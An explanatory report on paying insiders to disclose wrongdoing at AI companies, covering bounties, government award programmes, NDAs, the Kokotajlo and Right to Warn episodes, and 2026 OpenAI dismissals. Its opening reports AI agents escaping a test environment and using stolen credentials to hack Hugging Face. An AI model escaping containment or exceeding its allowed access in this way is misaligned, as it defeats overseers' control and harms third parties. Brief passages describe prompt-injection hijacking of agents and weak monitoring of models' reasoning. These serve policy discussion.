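# Paying for Insider Disclosures at AI Companies: Bounties, Donations, and Their Legal and Ethical Risks

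## What AI insiders risk by speaking, and the ways to pay them

Some governments pay people who report wrongdoing at the organisations they work for, and private donors occasionally do something similar. The practice is old in tax, fraud and securities cases but mostly untried in artificial intelligence, where the people who build and test the most capable systems often learn of dangerous practices before regulators or journalists do. These insiders may be current or former employees, contractors, or outside evaluators, and all have non-public knowledge of a company.

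In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the models' release on schedule. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives gave this account of the warning and the reply in a letter to OpenAI that cited The New York Times, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

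Would money bring warnings like that one out of the company in time to matter? It could also put the payer and the insider in legal danger and make insiders' reports less reliable. Paying more for more alarming stories gives insiders a reason to exaggerate, and paying for documents gives them a reason to take ones they have no right to take.

Some insiders already talk. AIWI, an organisation that helps AI insiders find legal advice, catalogued 30 selected anonymous disclosures from between March 2025 and February 2026 in *Anonymous Sources*. It classed 16 of them as AI safety cases. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. In another, an anonymous Meta employee exposed an internal policy that allowed "sensual" chatbot conversations with children. Meta revised the policy, and 44 state attorneys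 general wrote to AI companies. AIWI defines safety cases loosely, including a story about stalled data-centre deals, and a hand-picked list cannot show how much stays hidden. Still, AIWI reports no payment to any of these sources, so anyone who argues for paying insiders has to show what money would add.

### Six forms of payment

People who discuss "paying whistleblowers" can mean quite different transactions.

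| Form | Who pays | For what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | A government, under published rules | Information that leads to a sanction or a recovery of money | After the case succeeds |
| Private bounty | A private person or group | Information that the payer specified beforehand | On delivery, under a promise made in advance |
| Prize | Usually a private person or group | A disclosure that has already happened | Afterwards, with no earlier promise |
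| Loss compensation | A donor or fund | Some of the pay, equity or legal costs an insider loses by disclosing | After the loss, though the donor may commit earlier |
| Legal defence grant | A donor or fund | Lawyers' fees | Before the disclosure or during a dispute |
| Donation to a publisher | Anyone | The work of a person or outlet that publishes leaked material | At any time; the source gets nothing |

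Promising a payment in advance creates most of the incentive for insiders, but also much of the legal risk. A donor who offers $100,000 for a specific internal document may be asking someone to break a contract or a law. Lawyers use "solicitation" to mean asking or encouraging someone to commit an unlawful act. A prize carries less of this risk because the donor decides to pay after the insider has acted. But if a donor gives a prize every year, the next insider can reasonably expect one, and the prize starts to work like a bounty.

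The condition for payment also affects how much to trust the information. A government pays an award only after a case succeeds, so investigators have already had to test the claim. A private bounty is due when the payer is satisfied, and the payer may be easy to satisfy. Loss compensation depends on what the insider lost, so a more frightening story should not earn a larger sum. But it only reduces the losses of insiders already inclined to speak, and gives those who would rather stay quiet and keep their jobs no reason to come forward.

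Loss compensation and legal defence grants can both cover legal costs, but a grant can also pay for a lawyer before the insider has disclosed anything, when advice can still prevent a mistake. A donation to a publisher does not reduce the source's losses, though it may help the publisher keep accepting material from sources.

Any payment to an insider also leaves a record. An anonymous source who accepts money has to trust the payer, and probably a bank, with their identity.

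### Why a bug bounty is something else

Private bounties are different from the bug bounties that technology companies run, despite the similar name. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its products and report them to the company itself. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety problems, alongside its existing one for security holes.

Under OpenAI's public programme, researchers can report cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. They can also report model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account suspensions. The programme excludes general jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its content rules), although OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on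 particular dangers such as biological risk. OpenAI gave no reward amounts in the announcement.

In a bug bounty, the company authorises the testing, receives the report and decides whether it qualifies, so an outside researcher who follows the rules betrays no confidence. Bug bounties can make products safer, but they do not help an insider whose complaint is about the company's own conduct. OpenAI's programme, for example, pays for flaws in products, not for reports that managers shortened a safety test or ignored its result. Its announced rules also do not provide for sending reports to a regulator or the public.

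### What an insider signs, owns and owes

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which a person promises not to reveal a company's confidential information. Technology workers commonly sign one when they join a company, and it usually still applies after they leave. A non-disparagement clause goes further by barring the signer from criticising the company, which can include criticism based entirely on public facts.

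Equity is a stake in the company, and at a fast-growing AI company it can be worth far more than an employee's salary. It normally vests in stages, meaning that employees come to own another portion after each period of work. Vested equity is in effect pay they have already earned, but it can be hard to turn into cash because a private company's shares have no open market and holders often depend on the company for a chance to sell.

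A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's design or a training method can qualify. Trade secret law can apply to people who never signed an agreement with the company or worked there, including a buyer who knows that the seller had no right to share the secret. In the United States, the owner can sue, and deliberate theft can be a federal crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover giving the secret to a newspaper or a private safety group.

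An AI insider cannot easily separate these obligations from the safety concern, because the document that best proves a danger may also describe how the company builds its systems.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on its governance and safety teams, mainly on forecasting. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong, writing that he feared the company was putting speed ahead of safety. In May he disclosed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, giving up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates valued the equity at $1.7 to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

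On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Departing staff who signed permanently gave up the right to criticise OpenAI publicly or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. The arrangement seems to have dated from 2017. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it had stayed secret because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk about it.

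OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox article, and Piper later confirmed that it had contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The day after the article, Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. In a memo to former staff, OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the clauses also bound the company. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release. One estimate on LessWrong is that more than 500 people may have signed.

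If the memo was accurate, OpenAI had never carried out its threat, and Kokotajlo lost none of his vested equity by refusing. But he had no way of knowing that when he refused, and he feared losing up to $2 million. A fund that repaid losses afterward would have paid him nothing for the equity, since he apparently lost none, so only a commitment made before he decided could have made his choice easier.

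His refusal also gave him only limited freedom to speak. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. Even if a donor had replaced all of his equity, he could not have lawfully published confidential documents.

### The Right to Warn letter

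The publicity helped bring other insiders together. On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had formerly worked there, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and manipulation to a loss of control over AI systems that could lead to human extinction. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing such concerns outside their companies. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* led with this complaint. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

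They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation through vested equity;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
- a culture that lets staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

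The last demand was the boldest because it asked companies to tolerate breaches of their own NDAs. The signatories wanted companies to stop penalizing speech, and they did not ask for money. They did receive legal representation, which money can buy, but the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig provided it for free.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In October 2024 the company published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation. AIWI warned that those protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, but it removed them and promised not to enforce the old ones.

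In January 2026, the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, rated companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. Former OpenAI staff had complained to the federal securities regulator in July 2024 that the company's agreements also made employees waive government awards.

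### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI's next dispute concerned current employees rather than people leaving under exit agreements. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two safety researchers and a research programme manager. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) relays an allegation, made to Bloomberg by an unnamed person, that the three had given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

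OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had uncovered a pattern of misconduct. After they responded publicly, the company repeated its position in a post on X that mentioned "a thorough investigation", quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News reported that OpenAI insisted the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify what information it said they had mishandled.

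The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) covers the letter and their individual statements. They denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never completed her request to remove it. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

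According to reports in late October, OpenAI had checked the personal phones of the three and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The three maintained that they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November, Constantin reported.

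Critics regard the affair as retaliation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The three argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Their point about the conflicting signals still holds, because employees whose job includes talking to evaluators need to know what the job allows them to share.

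In an earlier case, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, was more cautious. He wrote that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but he knew of no law that protects disclosure to a private safety organisation and thought there probably should not be one. Nolan (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and concluded that the researchers would probably not qualify for protection. Bullock wrote this before the three had told their side, and he reserved judgement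 on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak may have had authority to talk to METR but told it more than OpenAI allowed. It is equally possible that OpenAI used a vague rule to remove people whose contacts it disliked. Nobody outside has seen the material, and nothing published establishes that it revealed a danger. ABC News' account mentions no payment to the three, and OpenAI's quoted statements do not allege one. The episode is therefore evidence of what insiders risk, but not of how money affects their disclosures. It does suggest how a payment could hurt an insider, because OpenAI would have had a much simpler explanation for removing the three if they had been paid.

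The three also wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". That is their impression, but staff have other reasons for caution. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles with company records and find out who had seen the leaked information.

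### When the danger breaks no law

An insider who wants both money and legal protection would do best to go to a government, but governments normally pay an award only when they impose a sanction or recover money. If a programme pays 20% of what the state collects, an insider gets $2 million from a $10 million fine. If no one has broken a law, there is no fine and so no award.

The Right to Warn signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. A company that cuts its safety testing from months to days may be reckless without committing any offence. So may a company that releases a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, as Koch and his co-authors note OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. The two employees who warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were describing a bad practice,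 but it is far from obvious which law, if any, it violated at the time. Newer statutes on advanced AI have narrowed this gap, but only for the duties they spell out.

Private payments don't depend on a fine, so a donor can offer a bounty, a prize or compensation for losses in return for information about conduct that is dangerous but legal. Private money is most useful in such cases, but they are also where insiders have the least legal protection. Their reports may not count as protected disclosures, which are reports that the law forbids an employer to punish.

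## US government award programmes: how they pay and what studies found

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, runs the government award programme with the fullest public record. Congress created the programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. It covers violations of securities law, which mostly means deceiving or cheating investors, so it does not apply when an AI company endangers the public but tells its investors the truth.

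### One tip through the SEC programme

Suppose an engineer learns that her AI company raised money by telling investors that all its models had passed certain security tests, some of which it had never run. She can file a tip on the SEC's website, declaring under penalty of perjury that it is true. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), she cannot get an award if she has told only a newspaper or another agency and not the SEC.

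A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously if a lawyer files for her and she gives the lawyer a signed copy of the form. But she will have to identify herself to the SEC before it pays her, according to *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC tries to keep names secret, though it may have to produce documents that reveal her identity if the case goes to court. If she works on a small testing team, the facts she reports may also identify her.

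The engineer must come forward voluntarily and with original information, as defined in *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Her tip is voluntary only if she sends it before the SEC, Congress or certain other authorities ask her about the subject. It is original if it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and the SEC did not already have it from someone else. Merely repeating news reports does not count, and neither does information that a US court finds she obtained by committing a crime. She could therefore lose the award as well as her job if she broke into a colleague's files.

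An engineer may complain to her managers before going to the SEC. If she reports to the SEC within 120 days, it treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she complained internally. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have already reported to the SEC. An engineer who loses her job after reporting only internally would need protection from another law.

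SEC staff review every tip and pass the promising ones to investigators. The agency generally does not comment on its investigations, so a whistleblower may hear nothing for years. If her information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and she has 90 days to apply for an award. Staff may contact her as a courtesy, but she is responsible for watching for the notice.

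A whistleblower's award is between 10% and 30% of the money that the authorities collect. If the company pays $12 million, she gets between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. The SEC pays awards from a fund of penalties collected from violators. She gets no award if the company is bankrupt and pays nothing, however good her information was.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

The SEC may weigh only the factors in the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*. It can raise the award percentage if the information was important, or if the whistleblower helped investigators understand it, used the company's internal reporting system or suffered unusual hardship for reporting. It can lower the percentage if she took part in the violation, waited unreasonably long to report it or obstructed internal reporting.

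If a 30% award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, the maximum, to a claimant with no negative factors, unless she gave only limited help. The engineer in the example would probably receive $3.6 million. The SEC may raise an award if it considers the dollar amount too small, but it may not reduce an award for being too large.

The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed reporting. In a July 2026 order, it awarded about $3.5 million to someone who had known of the misconduct for at least 27 months before reporting it, including about a year after hiring a lawyer. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (Outten & Golden, 2026), a review by another firm that represents whistleblowers, describes this and another award that the SEC reduced for delay. Reducing awards for delay makes sense for fraud, where losses grow while insiders hesitate. It is harder on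 AI insiders, who may take months to work out whether a worrying practice is illegal, although the rule lets the SEC consider whether there was a legitimate reason for the delay.

### Claimants who took part in the wrongdoing

The SEC pays some whistleblowers who took part in the fraud they report, but it pays them less. People who know a fraud well have often helped to commit it, so a programme that refused them all would lose some of its best witnesses. In 2021 the SEC awarded $26 million to a claimant who had taken part in an illegal scheme and waited more than five years to report it, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). The claimant had identified key documents and witnesses and had not directed, planned or started the misconduct.

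Two further rules stop people from profiting from frauds they organised. A person convicted of a related crime gets no award, under the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*. The SEC also calculates awards without counting sanctions that the claimant has to pay, or sanctions against a company whose liability rests substantially on conduct that the claimant directed, planned or initiated, under the eCFR's *§ 240.21F-16 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*. If the engineer's boss had invented the false test results and then reported them, the SEC could exclude the company's entire $12 million, leaving him with no award.

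A claimant who knowingly makes a material false statement to the SEC normally loses eligibility, and the SEC can permanently bar that person from the programme. It can also permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims.

### Why some safety staff may not qualify

One group of exclusions is especially relevant to AI insiders. The SEC normally does not pay for information that people obtained because their main job was compliance or internal audit, or because they worked for an outside firm hired to do that work or to investigate possible legal violations. Company officers and directors face a similar limit when they learn of misconduct from someone else or through the company's own reporting system. Congress and the SEC did not want to pay people extra for handling problems that were already their duty to handle.

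It is unclear whether an AI safety tester's work counts as compliance. Testing whether a model can help design a weapon is research, but checking whether the company followed its published safety framework may be compliance. An outside evaluator hired by the company to check compliance would face the same problem.

These people can still qualify if they report at least 120 days after telling a senior compliance or legal officer or their supervisor. They can also qualify by reporting sooner if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors. According to Outten & Golden, the SEC used that exception in June 2026 to grant a chief compliance officer the full 30%, though it had not yet collected any money for the award. The exception covers injury to "financial interest or property", so danger to the public would not be enough by itself.

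### How many people the SEC pays, and how long they wait

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Tips | People paid | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 24,980 | 47 | Over $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | Over $60 million |
| 2026, to 10 August | Not yet published | 25, plus two orders without amounts | Over $88 million |

Two people inflated the SEC's tip counts, together sending about 12,000 tips in 2025 and over 14,000 the year before, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Without their tips, the count rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000, while total awards fell by three quarters from the figure in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). This doesn't show that people are indifferent to money, because awards are for tips made years earlier, and few people who reported in 2025 could have known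 how little the SEC would pay that year.

For the same reason, dividing 48 by 27,000 does not give anyone's chance of being paid. The outcomes for people who apply are a better guide. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 applicants in final orders, often because its staff had never used their information. It reduced eight awards for delay and four because the claimant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

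Three awards, of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, made up nearly 90% of SEC whistleblower award money in fiscal year 2026, according to Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The title is wrong about the average, which rose to about $3.5 million per person from $1.25 million the year before. But the typical award was small, with 14 people receiving less than $500,000. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

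Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and denials on technical grounds defeat the programme's purpose, because only large sums persuade senior executives to come forward. Kohn earns his living from such cases, but he has a point about well-paid insiders. A one-in-five chance of $500,000 is worth $100,000 on average before the lawyer's share, which will not tempt someone who could lose $2 million in equity.

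The SEC's 2025 report gives no waiting times, so the figures on delay are older. In December 2022 the SEC's inspector general found that whistleblowers waited more than a year on average for a final decision on their award after the authorities had used their information to win a case. Before late 2019 the average had been nearly four years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). These waits do not include the investigation itself, and the SEC may put off judging a claim until the defendant has used up every appeal.

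### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act instead lets a private person sue anyone who defrauds the federal government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues on the king's behalf as well as their own. Congress passed the Act in 1863 to target suppliers who cheated the Union army, and strengthened it in 1986.

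A hospital billing clerk might find that her employer charges Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, for scans it never performed. She can file a complaint in federal court and give the Justice Department her evidence. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the department investigates. If the department takes over the case and wins, she normally gets 15% to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and get 25% to 30% if she wins. Defendants owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In early 2026, affiliates of the health company Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that two whistleblowers first brought. At 15% to 25%, the whistleblowers' share would be $83 million to $139 million.

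Unlike the SEC whistleblower, who depends on an agency to act, the billing clerk can take her employer to court herself. But this leaves her much more exposed, because her name usually becomes public when the court unseals the case, and the court can make her pay the defendant's costs if she pursues a clearly frivolous claim alone.

Recoveries under the False Claims Act reached a record $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to *DOJ Reports Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* by Whistleblower Partners, a firm that represented one of the Kaiser whistleblowers. In May 2026 the Justice Department promised to review new benefits-fraud suits faster (*Civil Division Moves Fast Track Benefits Fraud Enforcement*, 2026).

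Defendants are challenging the False Claims Act as unconstitutional. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed in the *Zafirov* case, ruling that Congress could not let a private person wield so much government power. A federal appeals court heard related arguments in March 2026 in *Penelow v. Janssen Products*, according to *Major Whistleblower Decisions of 2026*, a guide for lawyers. If the challenge succeeds, the SEC programme should be safer than the False Claims Act, because SEC whistleblowers only supply information and the agency decides whether to prosecute.

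### What field studies found

The main evidence that awards bring out information comes from comparing industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, more than auditors or the SEC. In health care, where fraud often means overbilling the government and employees can therefore sue for a share of the money recovered, they exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

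The gap of 27 percentage points is large, but rewards are not the only difference between health care and other industries. A clerk can recognise a false bill, while an accounting fraud may be visible only to a few senior people. Health care also made up only a small part of the sample. The sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden in either group. The study also checked whether health care had more frivolous suits and found no evidence that it did.

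They also found that in 82% of cases where the employee's name became known, the employee was fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. An award leaves an employee better off only if it outweighs that risk.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provided stronger causal evidence in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*. They compared False Claims Act suits across places where court decisions had led whistleblowers to expect different amounts of money. Where the expected payoff was higher, people filed more suits, and the government investigated for longer and joined and settled a larger share of them. If the money had mainly attracted meritless suits, the government should have joined a smaller share.

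This is the best field evidence that larger awards need not lower the quality of suits. But a court decision that raises a whistleblower's expected payoff may also make a case easier to win, which would explain some of the extra suits and settlements. Longer investigations may mean that the cases had more substance or that they were harder to sort out. The finding also concerns suits that lawyers have already screened, because few lawyers will work for a share of a case they expect to lose. A private donor who pays on delivery has no such filter. Laboratory experiments can vary the payment alone, and they bear more directly on whether rewards produce false reports.

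Other researchers have asked whether awards prevent wrongdoing. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), Jetson Leder-Luis examined large Medicare fraud cases started by whistleblowers and estimated what Medicare would have spent without those cases. He compared spending on each type of treatment at issue with spending on other treatments that had previously followed a similar path. He estimated that cases with $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion. These were big, successful cases, so the average suit presumably saves much less. The study measures the effect of enforcement after whistleblowers came forward, but it doesn't estimate how many would have done so without payment.

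In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether companies committed less accounting fraud once their staff could earn SEC awards. The law covered every public company at the same time, so there was no unaffected group. Berger and Lee instead used as their comparison companies that already faced a similar threat under state false-claims laws because state pension funds held their shares. The likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to this comparison group.

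That estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same path without Dodd-Frank, and many other things changed after 2010. Researchers also cannot observe undetected fraud, so they must rely on cases that surface or on warning signs in the accounts. Because Dodd-Frank introduced awards and stronger protection against retaliation together, either could have caused a drop in fraud.

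Money can also encourage reporting by reducing the financial harm of retaliation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that when US states made unemployment benefits more generous, workers filed more workplace-safety complaints with the federal regulator, even though none of them stood to earn an award. This study is closer to the AI case than most of the others because it concerns safety rather than fraud, and a cushion against job loss rather than an award. However, unemployment benefits are tiny compared with AI employees' equity, and workplace safety has a regulator with detailed rules to enforce.

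Based on these studies, awards probably increase the number of useful fraud reports, at least where a government checks the reports. The studies provide little evidence about warnings of legal but dangerous conduct.

### What an AI employee could be paid for today

The engineer in the example has a plausible SEC case because her company lied to investors about tests that mattered to the value of their shares. The company does not have to be listed on a stock exchange, because securities-fraud law also covers private sales of shares, which is how many AI companies raise money. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto point out that a private company may be covered by the programme if it has filed the form notifying the SEC of such a sale.

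The firm's guide lists several things AI employees might report: restrictive agreements, gaps between what a company says publicly and what it knows internally, failures to disclose major risks, and "underlying safety concerns" that might interest any federal agency. The last is much weaker than the others because a safety concern becomes a securities violation only if it involves something false or misleading that would matter to an investor. For example, a company that cuts testing from months to days may be committing securities fraud if it keeps telling investors that it tests for months.

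A whistleblower who reports false claims might receive no award even if the SEC penalises the company, because awards begin at $1 million in sanctions. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. An AI developer that raises billions could face far larger sanctions, but investors who have already accepted great risk may be harder to mislead, and many AI companies openly warn that their technology could be catastrophic.

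If an AI company knowingly bills a federal agency for a system that fails a security requirement in its contract, an employee may be able to sue under the False Claims Act, provided the requirement matters to the government's decision to pay. A promise on the company's website to develop AI responsibly would not be enough.

Employees can also report to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets and offers awards on similar terms, but few AI safety problems involve derivatives.

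### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

An award does not help an employee who has waived the right to it. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. In a letter to the SEC's chair that became public in July, their lawyer, Kohn, alleged that the agreements stopped employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any right to awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024).

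SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also applies the rule to agreements in which employees waive their right to a whistleblower award. Employees who sign these waivers can still report, but the SEC considers the loss of the incentive an obstacle in itself.

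In September 2023 the SEC acted on this view against a private company, fining the energy firm Monolith Resources $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. A year later it charged seven public companies under the same rule (Jenner & Block, *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*).

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protects employees' right to make protected disclosures, and noted that it had earlier removed non-disparagement terms, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In the quoted reply, OpenAI did not address the alleged waiver of awards. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had obtained the letter, wrote to Sam Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

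Kohn said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No public sanction against OpenAI over these agreements is known. Because the SEC keeps investigations confidential, its silence could mean that it rejected the complaint, is still investigating it or never took it up.

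The whistleblowers might not earn an award even if they were right, because a penalty the size of Monolith's would be too small to qualify. Some penalties are larger, such as the $18 million J.P. Morgan Securities paid in January 2024 over agreements that discouraged clients from reporting to the SEC.

### Paying sooner: the Justice Department's 2026 programme

In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that pays much earlier and much less. A person whose tip leads to criminal charges for certain kinds of fraud can receive $10,000 to $30,000 without waiting for a conviction, a fine or the end of any appeal. The department said the programme was meant to address the uncertainty of existing ones. Its own scheme for reporting corporate crime, for example, pays only after the government has seized assets. A person who receives the early payment may still receive a larger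 award later if the case produces a large penalty.

The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) requires tips to be voluntary, truthful, original and in writing, and the person must cooperate fully. Anyone who actively participated in the fraud is ineligible, which is a stricter rule than the SEC's. The programme covers health care fraud and fraud against programmes run by listed federal departments, with an emphasis on hospices, home health care and day care.

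The programme was meant to give whistleblowers certainty, but the White House and the Justice Department have described its payments differently. President Trump said people would get 1% of the fraud they reported, with no limit, and that he would decide who deserved it, CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026) reports. The department's published rules make payment discretionary and anticipate no more than $30,000 per tip, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026). The White House also spoke of tips that lead to a conviction or a significant enforcement action, while the department ties payment to criminal charges, which can come years before a conviction.

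The White House put the size of the programme at $25 million (Superville, 2026, *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program*). If all of that went on awards, it would pay about 830 people the maximum award or 2,500 the minimum. Within days, an official said the new tip line had received thousands of tips (Bacall, 2026, *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch*), but it is not yet known how many were useful.

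Paying when charges are filed solves only part of the timing problem, because prosecutors must investigate first and the whistleblower may lose a job long before a grand jury acts. The programme weakens the link between the award and the size of the fine, which would help with serious offences that bring in little money. It covers only crimes, and AI safety is not on its list of subjects. An employee who showed that an AI contractor had defrauded a Department of War programme might qualify. The $30,000 could pay for some legal help or a few months' rent, but it would be very small compared with the equity that Kokotajlo thought he was giving up.

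## Britain's rejection of rewards in 2014 and its later change of course

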